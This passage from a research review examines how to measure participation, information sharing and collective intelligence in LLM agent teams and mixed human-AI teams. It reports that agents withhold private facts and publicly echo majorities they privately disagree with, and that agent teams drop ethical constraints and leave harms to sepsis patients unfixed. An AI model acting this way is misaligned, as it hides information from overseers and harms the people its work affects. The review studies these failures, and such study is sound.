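Researchers can measure how equally agents contribute words and new facts, and how equally they influence the answer. A common index for all three is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero when everyone has the same amount. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) applies it to the number of tasks each agent completes, and *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) subtracts it from 1 to score how equally students take part.

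In small teams the Gini coefficient can't reach 1. If one of three agents does everything, it is only 0.67. Dividing by the highest possible value corrects this, and the resulting score runs from 0 (one agent contributes everything) to 1 (all contribute equally):

evenness = 1 − (sum of the differences between all pairs of agents) / [(*n* − 1) × team total].

Researchers can easily count the words each agent contributes. To count facts, they need a list of what each agent was given, and they credit each fact to the first agent that states it. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) similarly counted the distinct facts each person raised in human groups and reported the lowest and highest counts in each group. To measure an agent's influence, researchers can rerun the discussion without it and record how often the team's answer changes.

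Suppose three agents speak ten times each, but agent C supplies every new fact. Researchers then remove each agent in turn and rerun the discussion 20 times without it.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Words | 900 | 700 | 400 | 0.75 |
| New facts | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Reruns with a changed answer when the agent is absent | 2 | 4 | 14 | 0.40 |

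The facts and the reruns show that this team depends almost entirely on C, even though all members take the same number of turns and C looks like the least important member by word count.

The influence scores need correcting because a team of language models may change its answer even when no agent is removed. If the answer changes in 2 of 20 reruns with all three agents, removing A had no effect beyond chance. Subtracting 2 from each agent's count leaves 0, 2 and 12, and the evenness of influence falls from 0.40 to 0.14.

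Removing one agent at a time can also hide influence. If two agents hold the same decisive fact, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both score zero. This will be common among copies of one model, so researchers should also remove agents in pairs. They should record whether each removal made the answer better or worse, because an agent that misleads its team also has influence.

An evenness of zero for facts is appropriate if C was the only agent with private facts. But if each agent had six, A and B disclosed none of the twelve they held between them. Researchers should therefore report the evenness score together with the fraction of its private facts that each agent disclosed.

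### Facts that agents keep to themselves

Agents do badly on HiddenBench, the hidden-profile tasks described earlier, mainly because they disclose too little information. Li and colleagues tested 15 models on all 65 tasks. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1%, but more capable models did not reliably do better. For example, GPT-5 variants were little better in groups than the much smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

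Longer discussion did not solve the problem. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 10.8% of the time after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. These figures are imprecise, but all are far below the 73.3% accuracy of agents that had every fact. Telling the agents to share everything they knew raised accuracy to only 46.7%.

Li and colleagues tested whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them by making each agent disclose everything in its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the agents could evidently use the facts once they had them. Adding a secretary agent that summarised the discussion each round helped less, because it could only repeat what others had already disclosed. Accuracy with the secretary was 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

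A milder change also worked well. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% this way, compared with 3.7% in ordinary discussion.

The size of that gain is uncertain because the starting figures look too low. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% over the full benchmark but only 17.3% in ordinary discussion on these 18 tasks, and the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain so large a gap. This doubt does not affect the high scores after disclosure.

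Larger groups did worse. Groups of three GPT-4.1 agents were right 51.4% of the time, and groups of seven were right 2.3% of the time. The exact size of the decline is unreliable because groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and the largest groups had only five. But we should expect some decline if a group needs every fact to answer correctly. If each agent independently discloses its fact 70% of the time, four agents disclose all their facts in 24% of discussions, and seven agents do so in 8%.

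### Dissent that agents withhold

Agents may also withhold disagreement. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a simple model to work out when this prevents a team from correcting itself. In the model, the team chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and most members start out wrong.

When an agent's own answer differs from the majority's, the agent withholds it and states the majority's answer with probability *w*. An agent that does so also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability *a*. If it speaks up instead, the visible disagreement leads agents to reconsider, and their answers move towards the right one at a net rate γ. While agents with the right answer are still rare, each round multiplies their number by

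1 − *wa* + (1 − *w*)γ.

They become more common only if (1 − *w*)γ is greater than *wa*, which means that *w* has to be below

critical withholding rate = γ / (γ + *a*).

With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the critical rate is 0.55. If agents withhold dissent more often than that, the few with the right answer give way to the majority. The result assumes that each agent sees at least three others, because with only one other agent in view, a single correct statement is already the majority.

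Mansuri and colleagues then tested nine language models in teams of four or five. In each of three rounds, every agent published one answer and could disclose at most one private fact. They also asked each agent separately what it would answer if nobody else could see it. They told some teams to be honest and others to value cohesion, and gave the rest neither instruction.

Teams withheld more dissent when told to value cohesion. The further a team's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less it gained from discussion. This pattern appeared on the study's own hidden-profile task, on HiddenBench and on a test of medical diagnosis, but it was unclear on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Every agent had the same number of turns, so differences in turn-taking can't explain these results.

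The researchers also intervened in the discussions of four models. When their program replaced each agent's public answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When it published each agent's private answer instead, only GPT-4o-mini gained more, because the other three models' public and private answers already matched.

Silent disagreement was thus a problem for one of the four models. The measure of withholding also includes rounds in which an agent changed its mind after seeing new evidence. For models that reason before answering, both the shared evidence and the agent's private answer favoured the majority in most of the rounds counted as withholding, so the agent probably agreed with the majority in many of them.

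These reasoning models had a different fault. They disclosed mainly the facts that supported their own answer. A team's accuracy is roughly the share of rounds in which it pools enough facts, multiplied by how often it then answers correctly. For example, a hypothetical strong model that pools enough facts 40% of the time and uses them correctly 90% of the time is right 36% of the time, while a weaker model with rates of 70% and 60% is right 42% of the time. Like the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini pooled more facts and used them less well, but gained more from discussion. Turning reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, increased the gain for all six models tested that way.

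The mathematical model doesn't include agents disclosing facts, and it underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong majority. Teams recovered when private facts reached the rest of the team. To remedy wrong majorities, agents therefore need to disclose evidence against their own view as well as state their disagreement.

### Equal turns with unequal influence

Agents can take equal turns and still influence one another to very different degrees. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) ran 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five different models labelled the themes of online comments. The models spoke in a fixed sequence, and their labels became more alike. In discussions among five models using one of the prompts, an index of shared wording rose from 0.62 with one round to 0.72 with four.

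The study traced influence by comparing each model's output with what every other model had written in the previous round. Llama 3.3 became more influential by the middle of the discussion, particularly on Gemma and Mistral, while DeepSeek increasingly took up the others' content. But similarity is weak evidence of influence, because two models may reach the same label independently. Rerunning the discussions without Llama would have been a better test. The comments also have no correct label, so the study can't show whether agreement improved the labels.

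Muralidharan and colleagues compared flat teams, in which agents answered as equals and then voted, with hierarchical teams, in which a leader gave instructions and made the final decision. They used four small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four tests. Flat teams scored 5.26 points higher on average, but the difference was significant on only two of the tests. (The accuracies they list by model and test imply a larger average, about 8 points.)

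This result is only weak evidence that equal participation helps, because the flat teams voted on their answers while a single agent decided for each hierarchical team. A vote among several answers may be more reliable than one small model's judgement. A fairer comparison would have both kinds of team decide the same way, either by vote or through one agent.

The tone of a discussion can also change without much effect on the result. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, told all the agents in a team to be very unkind, uncooperative and distrustful. Among GPT-4o agents writing software, the share of communication that was questions, disagreements and suggestions rose from 44% to 93%; the rest was acknowledgements. The table shows how many project milestones the teams completed, as judged by a language model.

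| Model | Coding: ordinary prompt | Coding: disagreeable | Research ideas: ordinary prompt | Research ideas: disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 5.8 |

Only Grok-3 did statistically significantly worse at coding, whereas three of the four models did much worse at developing research ideas. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that code has to obey formal rules even when the agents discuss it rudely, while a research proposal depends on the discussion itself. This explanation is plausible, but with only five coding tasks, the study could easily have missed moderate losses for GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

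Hostile wording caused part of the damage. When the prompt instead asked agents to be direct and sceptical of consensus, GPT-4o's research score recovered to 8.9, but Grok-3's and DeepSeek's stayed low. The researchers also tried a single disagreeable agent in the first, second or third position of an otherwise ordinary team. They recommend putting such a critic first, though none of the 18 combinations of model, task and position did better than the same team without the critic. In a battery of varied tasks, a measure of how agents talk may therefore predict results on some tasks but not others.

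### When no agent takes responsibility

When members participate equally, each may also leave a problem to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agent teams on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. Agents that worked on a narrow part of the problem tended to drop the ethical constraints that applied to the whole problem.

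In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause with five Anthropic models. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job or a project manager divided it among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran the same model.

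With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem.

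The researchers then changed how the teams worked. A second task, a news recommender, required a similar trade-off between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second. The table shows the average gain in this score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

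| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Shared safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Naming a safety lead with authority to change any part of the program closed the average gap on the sepsis task, but on its own it did almost nothing for the recommender. Combining the safety lead with a safety document written by the project manager was the most reliable change overall. Group chat had inconsistent effects. On the sepsis task, it raised the score by 54 points for Mythos Preview and lowered it by 3 for Opus 4.6.

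Giving every agent equal responsibility did not close the gap on the sepsis task. In some teams, every coder was told to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system and to fix any problem, whoever had caused it. Eight agents with this instruction still achieved less than one agent with sole responsibility for the job. Having the coders review one another's work did not close the gap either.

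Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result better than the recommender result. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the sepsis program, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9. For the recommender it fell only from 12.4 to 10.4, so most of that gap must have another cause. The researchers also observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so testing may have coincided with something else that improved the program.

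Catching more sepsis cases raised the safety score but also meant treating more patients at higher cost, so the safety lead moved the team along a trade-off between safety and cost. The study takes a single agent's choice as the right balance between the two, and it covers only one company's models.

### When weight should follow knowledge

Equal influence works well when members are equally accurate and make different mistakes, but it wastes knowledge when some members are more accurate than others. Suppose three agents estimate a quantity with independent errors, and the error variance is 1 for the expert and 4 for each of the others. A simple average has a variance of (1 + 4 + 4) / 9 = 1, which is no better than the expert's estimate alone. The best weights are proportional to 1 divided by each variance, which gives the expert 67% and the others 17% each and reduces the variance to 0.67.

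Agent teams do not find such weights by themselves. The tendency to compromise that Pappu and colleagues observed was worse in larger teams. Designers therefore have to build in the weighting, for instance by letting the expert decide or counting its vote more heavily.

Giving an expert agent more weight requires good evidence about which agent is the expert. An agent's confidence and its share of the talk are poor guides. A record of accuracy on similar questions is better, as is knowing that one agent has seen the relevant documents. Without such evidence, unequal weights can do harm, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' star networks when a weak model was the hub.

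Agent teams need different rules for disclosing facts and for making decisions. At the start, nobody may know whose facts will matter, so every agent with private information should have a chance to disclose it. The decision can then depend most on the agents with the best evidence. Some duties, such as checking the finished work, need one agent to be responsible for them throughout. A team organised this way would score high on the share of private facts disclosed and low on evenness of influence, and both scores would indicate good design.

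### An experiment on speaking shares

None of these studies shows whether balanced talk itself improves a team's results. They changed instructions, roles, voting rules or access to facts, each of which can affect results in other ways. To isolate the effect of balance, researchers would have to assign speaking shares at random and keep everything else the same.

An experiment could give a team of four copies of one model a total of 4,000 tokens for discussion. In some runs each agent gets 1,000 tokens, and in others one randomly chosen agent gets 2,800 and the rest get 400 each. The model, the facts available to the team, the number of rounds and the final voting procedure stay the same, and the researchers randomise the speaking order separately. Even the smallest share must be large enough for an agent to state all its facts, since otherwise the experiment would only show that agents can't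 share facts without enough tokens.

The researchers would also vary where the private facts are. If balance helps by bringing out facts, the results should follow this pattern:

| Private facts | Expected effect of unequal shares |
|---|---|
| None, because all agents have the same context | Little or none |
| Spread evenly over the agents | Lower accuracy |
| Mostly held by one agent | Higher accuracy if that agent has the large share, lower if another does |

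If unequal speaking shares reduced accuracy even when all the agents had the same context, dominance would be the more likely explanation. A further condition could test this by automatically including every private fact in the first round of messages, as Li and colleagues did. Undisclosed facts could not then explain any remaining effect of speaking shares.

Agents may not use all the tokens they receive, so the researchers should compare teams by their assigned token shares and separately report the shares agents used. If a model writes more when it is confident, comparing teams by the shares used would bring back the confounding that random assignment is meant to remove.

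Detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% with 80% power takes about 385 independent runs per condition. Repeated runs on the same problem are not independent, so the runs should cover many problems, and each problem should appear in every condition. To learn whether balance contributes to a c factor, researchers would also have to repeat the experiment on several types of task, because an effect confined to hidden-profile tasks would not make a team better in general.

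## Measuring teams that mix people and AI

People tire, learn from one task to the next and can't be copied, so a team that includes them can't repeat a task hundreds of times as a team of agents can. The language models in a mixed team also complicate measurement, because they write far more than people do, can be used by many teams at once and may change between tests. Researchers have often measured how well people perform with AI, but have done little to establish whether a mixed team's score means the same thing as a human team's.

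### Is the AI a member, a tool or a facilitator?

*Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists several roles a language model can take in a study of groups: participant, interviewer, simulated environment, data analyst and "router", which passes summaries between people. For a team score, it matters most whether the AI counts as a member, a tool or a facilitator. An AI member has facts or a vote of its own, so its ability is part of the team's. An AI tool is equipment, like a calculator, and the team consists of the people alone. A facilitator guides the discussion but has no vote and no facts about the problem.

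The right baseline for a mixed team depends on the AI's role. A team with an AI member needs to be compared with both the AI alone and the people alone. An AI facilitator that knows nothing about the problem couldn't solve it alone, so the natural comparison is a similar group without a facilitator.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) points out that an AI may also have nothing at stake, while the people remain answerable for the result. The paper adds that the people and the AI each need an accurate idea of what the other knows, and that making either side smarter doesn't provide this. A battery for mixed teams should therefore include tasks on which the people and the AI have different facts.

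An AI model can write far more than the people on its team. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per five-minute discussion, while the three people it was helping wrote about 100 in total. A task that rewards volume, such as listing as many ideas as possible, would mostly measure the model.

Mixed teams that use the same model are also not independent of one another. Suppose 25 teams use each of four models, and the choice of model accounts for a tenth of the variance in the teams' scores. For conclusions about mixed teams in general, the formula for the effective number of independent views gives 100 / (1 + 24 × 0.1), so the 100 teams count as about 29 independent ones.

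A mixed team can change between tests even if its people stay the same, because companies update and withdraw models. Sucholutsky and colleagues mention that withdrawing the Codex models made research impossible to reproduce. If every team uses the updated model and gains equally, the teams' ranking stays the same, but a comparison with human teams tested earlier is no longer valid. If only some teams use it, the ranking also changes, and the c factor looks less stable than it is. Researchers can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights. Otherwise, they should run the AI alone on the same tasks at each test date to see whether its scores have changed.

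### Does a score mean the same in every kind of team?

A test has measurement invariance if a score means the same whichever kind of team earned it. Two teams with the same standing on c should then have the same expected score on every task, whether their members are people, agents or both. To check this, researchers add an intercept to the factor model:

score on task *i* = intercept of task *i* + (loading of task *i* × standing on c) + remainder.

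The intercept is the score to expect from a team with an average standing on the factor. Researchers fit the model to human, AI and mixed teams at the same time and require more and more of it to be equal. *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models* gives the usual order:

| Step | What must be the same in all kinds of team | What researchers can then compare |
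|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and the tasks that belong to each | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly c is related to other things, such as social sensitivity |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average c scores |
| Residual | The variance of the remainders as well | The spread of scores on single tasks |

If the model fits badly at the first step, the test ends. At each later step, researchers check how much the fit worsens. A common rule, which *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* applies to a dental questionnaire, allows the comparative fit index to fall by at most 0.010 and the RMSEA to rise by at most 0.015. Statisticians don't agree on these limits. When a step fails, researchers can constrain one task at a time to find the one responsible, then drop it or let its values differ.

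An invented example shows why intercepts matter. Suppose human and mixed teams have the same average c, and every pair of five tasks correlates at 0.28 in both. On one task, brainstorming, the AI's fast writing raises mixed teams' scores by one standard deviation, which raises their average over the five tasks by 0.2. Averages over five such tasks have a standard deviation of √[(1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5], or 0.65, so the mixed teams appear to be 0.31 standard deviations better. With 100 teams of each kind, that difference is statistically significant, even though both kinds work together equally well.

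Loadings can also differ between human and mixed teams. How quickly a human team edits a long document may depend on how well its members divide the work. If the AI does the editing in seconds in every mixed team, the score hardly depends on how well those teams cooperate, and the loading falls towards zero.

Agent-only teams might fail at the first step, because a single factor fitted the agent groups of Zhou and colleagues poorly. Researchers can't compare different kinds of team on a factor that doesn't describe one of them.

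Personality questionnaires give some reason to expect problems when tests designed for people are given to language models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) tried to apply these steps to language models, but their answers fitted every model of human personality so badly that the comparison could not begin. *GYROval* (2026) reports a larger study, in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 language models. Such questionnaires include reversed items, so that someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". The correlation between scores on ordinary and reversed items ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 in people but from +0.61 to +0.81 in language models, which suggests that the language models tended to agree with both.

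Tasks with right answers may transfer to models better than questionnaires do, because a tendency to agree can't raise a score on a mathematics problem. However, a test can look sound and still measure something different in models than in people. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Dorner and colleagues found that models' answers to a personality test could be highly consistent even when the answers lacked the structure found in people's. Similarly, a large first factor in mixed teams would not prove that the factor is the same one found in human teams.

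Some researchers consider full invariance too strict. *GYROval* notes that a widely used survey of human values fails the test between countries. A reasonable compromise would be to report which tasks behave alike in all three kinds of team and base comparisons on those. Nobody appears to have tried this with teams, and as of December 2026 no published study appears to have extracted a c factor from mixed teams.

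### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Many more studies have compared people working with AI against people alone, AI alone, or the better of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), they found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. The human-AI teams usually improved on the person without reaching strong synergy, as that term is used for other teams.

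According to MIT Sloan, where Malone works, combinations of people and AI were most promising when people alone did better than AI alone, and when the task was to create content. Most of the AI systems in those experiments are now far out of date, so the average results are weak evidence about current models. The pattern of when combinations do best may hold for longer, because it follows from how errors combine.

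Suppose a person and an AI each estimate a quantity without bias, and the AI's errors are typically half as large as the person's. If their errors correlate at ρ, the best weighted average gives the person's estimate a positive weight only when

ρ < AI's typical error / person's typical error,

which here means below 0.5. A plain average has to meet a much stricter condition. It beats the AI only if ρ is below −0.25, so the person would have to err in the opposite direction more often than not. As the AI improves and the person doesn't, both limits fall.

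*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions of this kind and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on several sets of real forecasting questions. Prompts designed to make the models err in the opposite direction from people helped little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that the more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the pair can outperform either one alone.

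Newer trials have had mixed results. In a 2024 trial described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, doctors diagnosing cases had a median score of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested forecasts of how well new ventures would do. It found that combining the best human expert's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, brought no improvement over the model alone.

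In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order. Human-AI teams scored 0.534 on the study's performance scale, about 10% above the 0.484 of the better of person and AI working alone. Everyone, including the AI alone, also had a conventional ordering algorithm's recommendation, so the result concerns what a person and a language model add to such an algorithm. The p-value of 0.0001 accounts for chance in who took part, but not in which sequences of customer demand the researchers chose, and they used only three.

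Mixed teams also did well in a study of diagnosis by Zöller and colleagues, which used more than 2,100 written medical cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combining doctors' diagnoses with those of five AI models gave the most accurate results. The teams were simulated from separate answers, so the results show that doctors and models made different enough errors for combining their answers to help. The study did not test whether a doctor and a model would work well together in conversation, which the trial with GPT-4 gives reason to doubt.

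### Separating ability alone from ability with AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) comes closest to a psychometric study of mixed teams. Riedl and Weidmann asked whether the people who do best alone also do best with AI. Their data came from ChatBench, an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning. Each person first answered three questions alone, then nine with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. There were 396 questions, and some people answered a question alone while others answered the same one with AI.

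The analysis uses item response theory, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together:

chance of a right answer alone = logistic(θ − β)

chance of a right answer with AI = logistic(κ − β − γ).

Here θ is the person's ability alone, κ is their ability with AI, β is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is the change in difficulty when they have the AI. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%, 1 giving 73% and −1 giving 27%. Someone with a θ of 0 has a 27% chance on a question with a β of 1. If that person's κ is 1 and γ is 0, their chance with AI is 50%.

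People working alone got 55.5% right. The results with AI depended less on the model than its own score would suggest.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 39% | 71% |
| Average gain for a person using it | 16 points | 24 points |
| Questions on which people changed from wrong to right | 25% | 29% |
| Questions on which people changed from right to wrong | 12.3% | 8.6% |

The gains are smaller than the 23 and 29 points Riedl and Weidmann reported in the paper's 2025 version. With either model, human-AI pairs still did better on average than their better member. The Llama result is more surprising because Llama was right less often than the people it helped.

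A single ability per person would not explain the data, since a model with both θ and κ predicted left-out answers clearly better than a model with one ability. θ and κ correlated at 0.34 across all participants, and at 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone, whose θ the researchers could estimate more precisely. Even if the correlation were 0.79, the top of the interval around 0.64, solo ability would leave 38% of the variance in κ unexplained.

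A person with no skill could score about 71% by always copying GPT-4o's answer, so κ might mostly measure willingness to copy. To test this, Riedl and Weidmann estimated κ separately on questions the AI could solve alone and questions it couldn't. The two estimates correlated at 0.80, so people who got the most from the AI on questions it could solve also tended to do best on the others. People also did better with the AI than alone on the questions it couldn't solve.

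They ran the same kind of analysis on older data from 1,621 people, some of whom had received fixed AI advice that they could not question or discuss. People with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. This suggests that the method doesn't always show synergy and that conversation may matter, though the two datasets also differed in their people, tasks and AI systems. People chatting with an AI may also spend longer on each question, which could explain some of the gain. Testing a group with the same extra time but no AI would show how much.

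The study also links ability with AI to social skill, one of the few things that correlated with a high c in 2010. Language models rated how far each person's messages took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with AI, while the link between ratings and solo performance was not distinguishable from zero. But that comparison only just reached significance (estimate 0.65, interval 0.02 to 1.26). The ratings also came from the prompts themselves, so a clear prompt could raise both the rating and the quality of the AI's reply even if the person had no insight into the AI. Riedl and Weidmann accept that they can't establish cause.

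κ is not a c factor, however well it predicts answers. Each person answered questions from only one subject, so the data can't show whether someone who works well with AI on mathematics also does so on moral reasoning. Each person also used only one model. A study of c in mixed teams would have to keep the same people and model together over several kinds of task, and also have the people and the AI do those tasks alone.

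### AI facilitators in human groups

An AI can affect a group without contributing any facts. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* compared 281 groups of five people who had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sports event. The task was a hidden profile, in which each member's own facts favoured the wrong city. Some groups had no help, some saw a message urging them to share information, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and often called on quiet members by name.

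Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. The extra facts came from quieter members. The member who contributed least added 0.41 more new facts on average, while the top contributor did not add more. Yet groups with GPT-4o chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without help, a difference that chance could explain.

The facts came up in discussion, but the groups didn't use them well. If the groups with GPT-4o had counted the advantages and disadvantages that members mentioned, 63% would have picked the best city. Across all groups, choices followed the facts about the tempting city much more closely than the facts about the best one.

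In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, 225 groups of three divided money among charities. One AI facilitator summarised the discussion and another watched for problems such as premature agreement. Neither made participation clearly more equal or significantly increased agreement, but many people who preferred having a facilitator said it made the discussion more inclusive. The facilitators also affected how groups divided the money. The Global Fund for Women's share was 3.8 points lower with the summarising facilitator and 5.5 points lower with the other. A facilitator could make an unusual proposal seem like a natural starting point by restating it, so even without a vote it may act partly as a member of the group.

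In a third experiment, an AI facilitator did improve decisions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. After each new message, GPT-5 scored whether it would help to summarize, nudge a quiet member or argue against the emerging choice, and it intervened only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. It didn't know the candidates' ratings. It wrote to everyone in some groups and to each member privately in others.

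| Experiment | Balance: without and with an AI facilitator | Result: without and with an AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| *Bringing Everyone to the Table* | Every member added a new fact in 39% and 61% of groups | Best choice in 31% and 23% of groups |
| *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* | Variance in turns of 2.22 without, 2.14 or 2.39 with | No significant change in agreement |
| Córdova and colleagues | Similar inequality in words | Correct choice in 32.6% and 56.5% of groups |

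Better decisions don't require more equal talk, at least as measured by word counts. One experiment improved decisions while the balance in words stayed about the same, and another improved balance without improving decisions. In the hiring task, the result was 56.5% with either a public or a private facilitator.

Several differences could explain why decisions improved in only one experiment. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, smaller groups and interventions that argued against early agreement. Their task was also easier, because people knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and the members' own information pointed them to different candidates rather than to the same wrong one.

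Part of the gain may have come from the facilitator helping members agree, rather than helping them work out the right answer. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the added successes could therefore be groups in which two members already had the right answer and the third came to agree with them. The researchers also excluded 48 groups, mostly because someone had not cast a final vote, which would bias the comparison if the facilitator affected who dropped out.

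Facilitators may also do better by saying less. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had a language model write its own facilitation rules from 432 conversations, then tested the rules in 462 new ones. The new facilitator used 29% fewer words than earlier versions with instructions written by experts, and people's ratings of friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. Agreement in the charity task also fell, from 88.2% to 83.8%, which could be chance. But the two sets of conversations came from separate studies without random assignment, and people in the second had lower expectations of AI from the start.

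### Balance among people or among all members?

A researcher who measures balance in a mixed team has to decide whether to count the AI's words, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two teams. The table shows how evenly words are divided among the members of two hypothetical teams, each with three people and one AI, on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for agents.

| | Words by the three people | Words by the AI | Evenness, people only | Evenness, all members |
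|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100, 100, 100 | 600 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Team B | 300, 150, 50 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The people in Team A write equal amounts, but the AI writes two thirds of the text. In Team B, one person writes six times as much as another, yet the team looks more balanced overall than Team A because the AI's contribution falls between theirs.

Whether to include the AI when calculating balance should depend on its role. If the AI is a facilitator or a tool, researchers should calculate balance over the people only, since the aim is usually to bring out what each of them knows. Including a facilitator would lower the score of even a perfect discussion. If three people contribute two new facts each and the facilitator has none to give, evenness is 1 over the three people but 0.67 over all four participants.

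An AI with private facts or a vote belongs in the calculation, because the team loses something if the others ignore it. Even then, balance in word counts is a poor target, because the AI can produce any number of words with almost no effort. Counting the new facts each member contributes, or measuring how the answer changes when a member is removed, treats people and AI more alike. Researchers should also report the AI's share separately, because neither evenness score for Team A would show that people wrote only a third of the discussion.

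The spread of people's ratings doesn't measure balance either. Liu and colleagues found that, with the new facilitator, members of the same group rated safety, comfort and friction more similarly, and they suggest this means the conversations were fairer. But average ratings had also moved closer to the end of the scale, where there is less room for people to differ.

### Asking people about the team

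Questionnaires are an easier alternative to measuring performance. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two. People use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate their partner in a single task, for example on whether it "made clear what it wanted to achieve". They use the Teaming Perception Scale to rate how much they felt part of a team, supported their partner and were supported by their partner. Both scales run from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree) and have a version for human partners.

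Attig and colleagues tried the scales on 409 people in three studies. In one, 94 students played the cooperative card game Hanabi with another person and with two computer players. In another, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, one of which failed to help. The remaining 133, drivers who used Tesla's route planner, answered only the cooperativity questions because the researchers judged that the planner had too little agency to count as a teammate. Both scales distinguished between partners of different quality.

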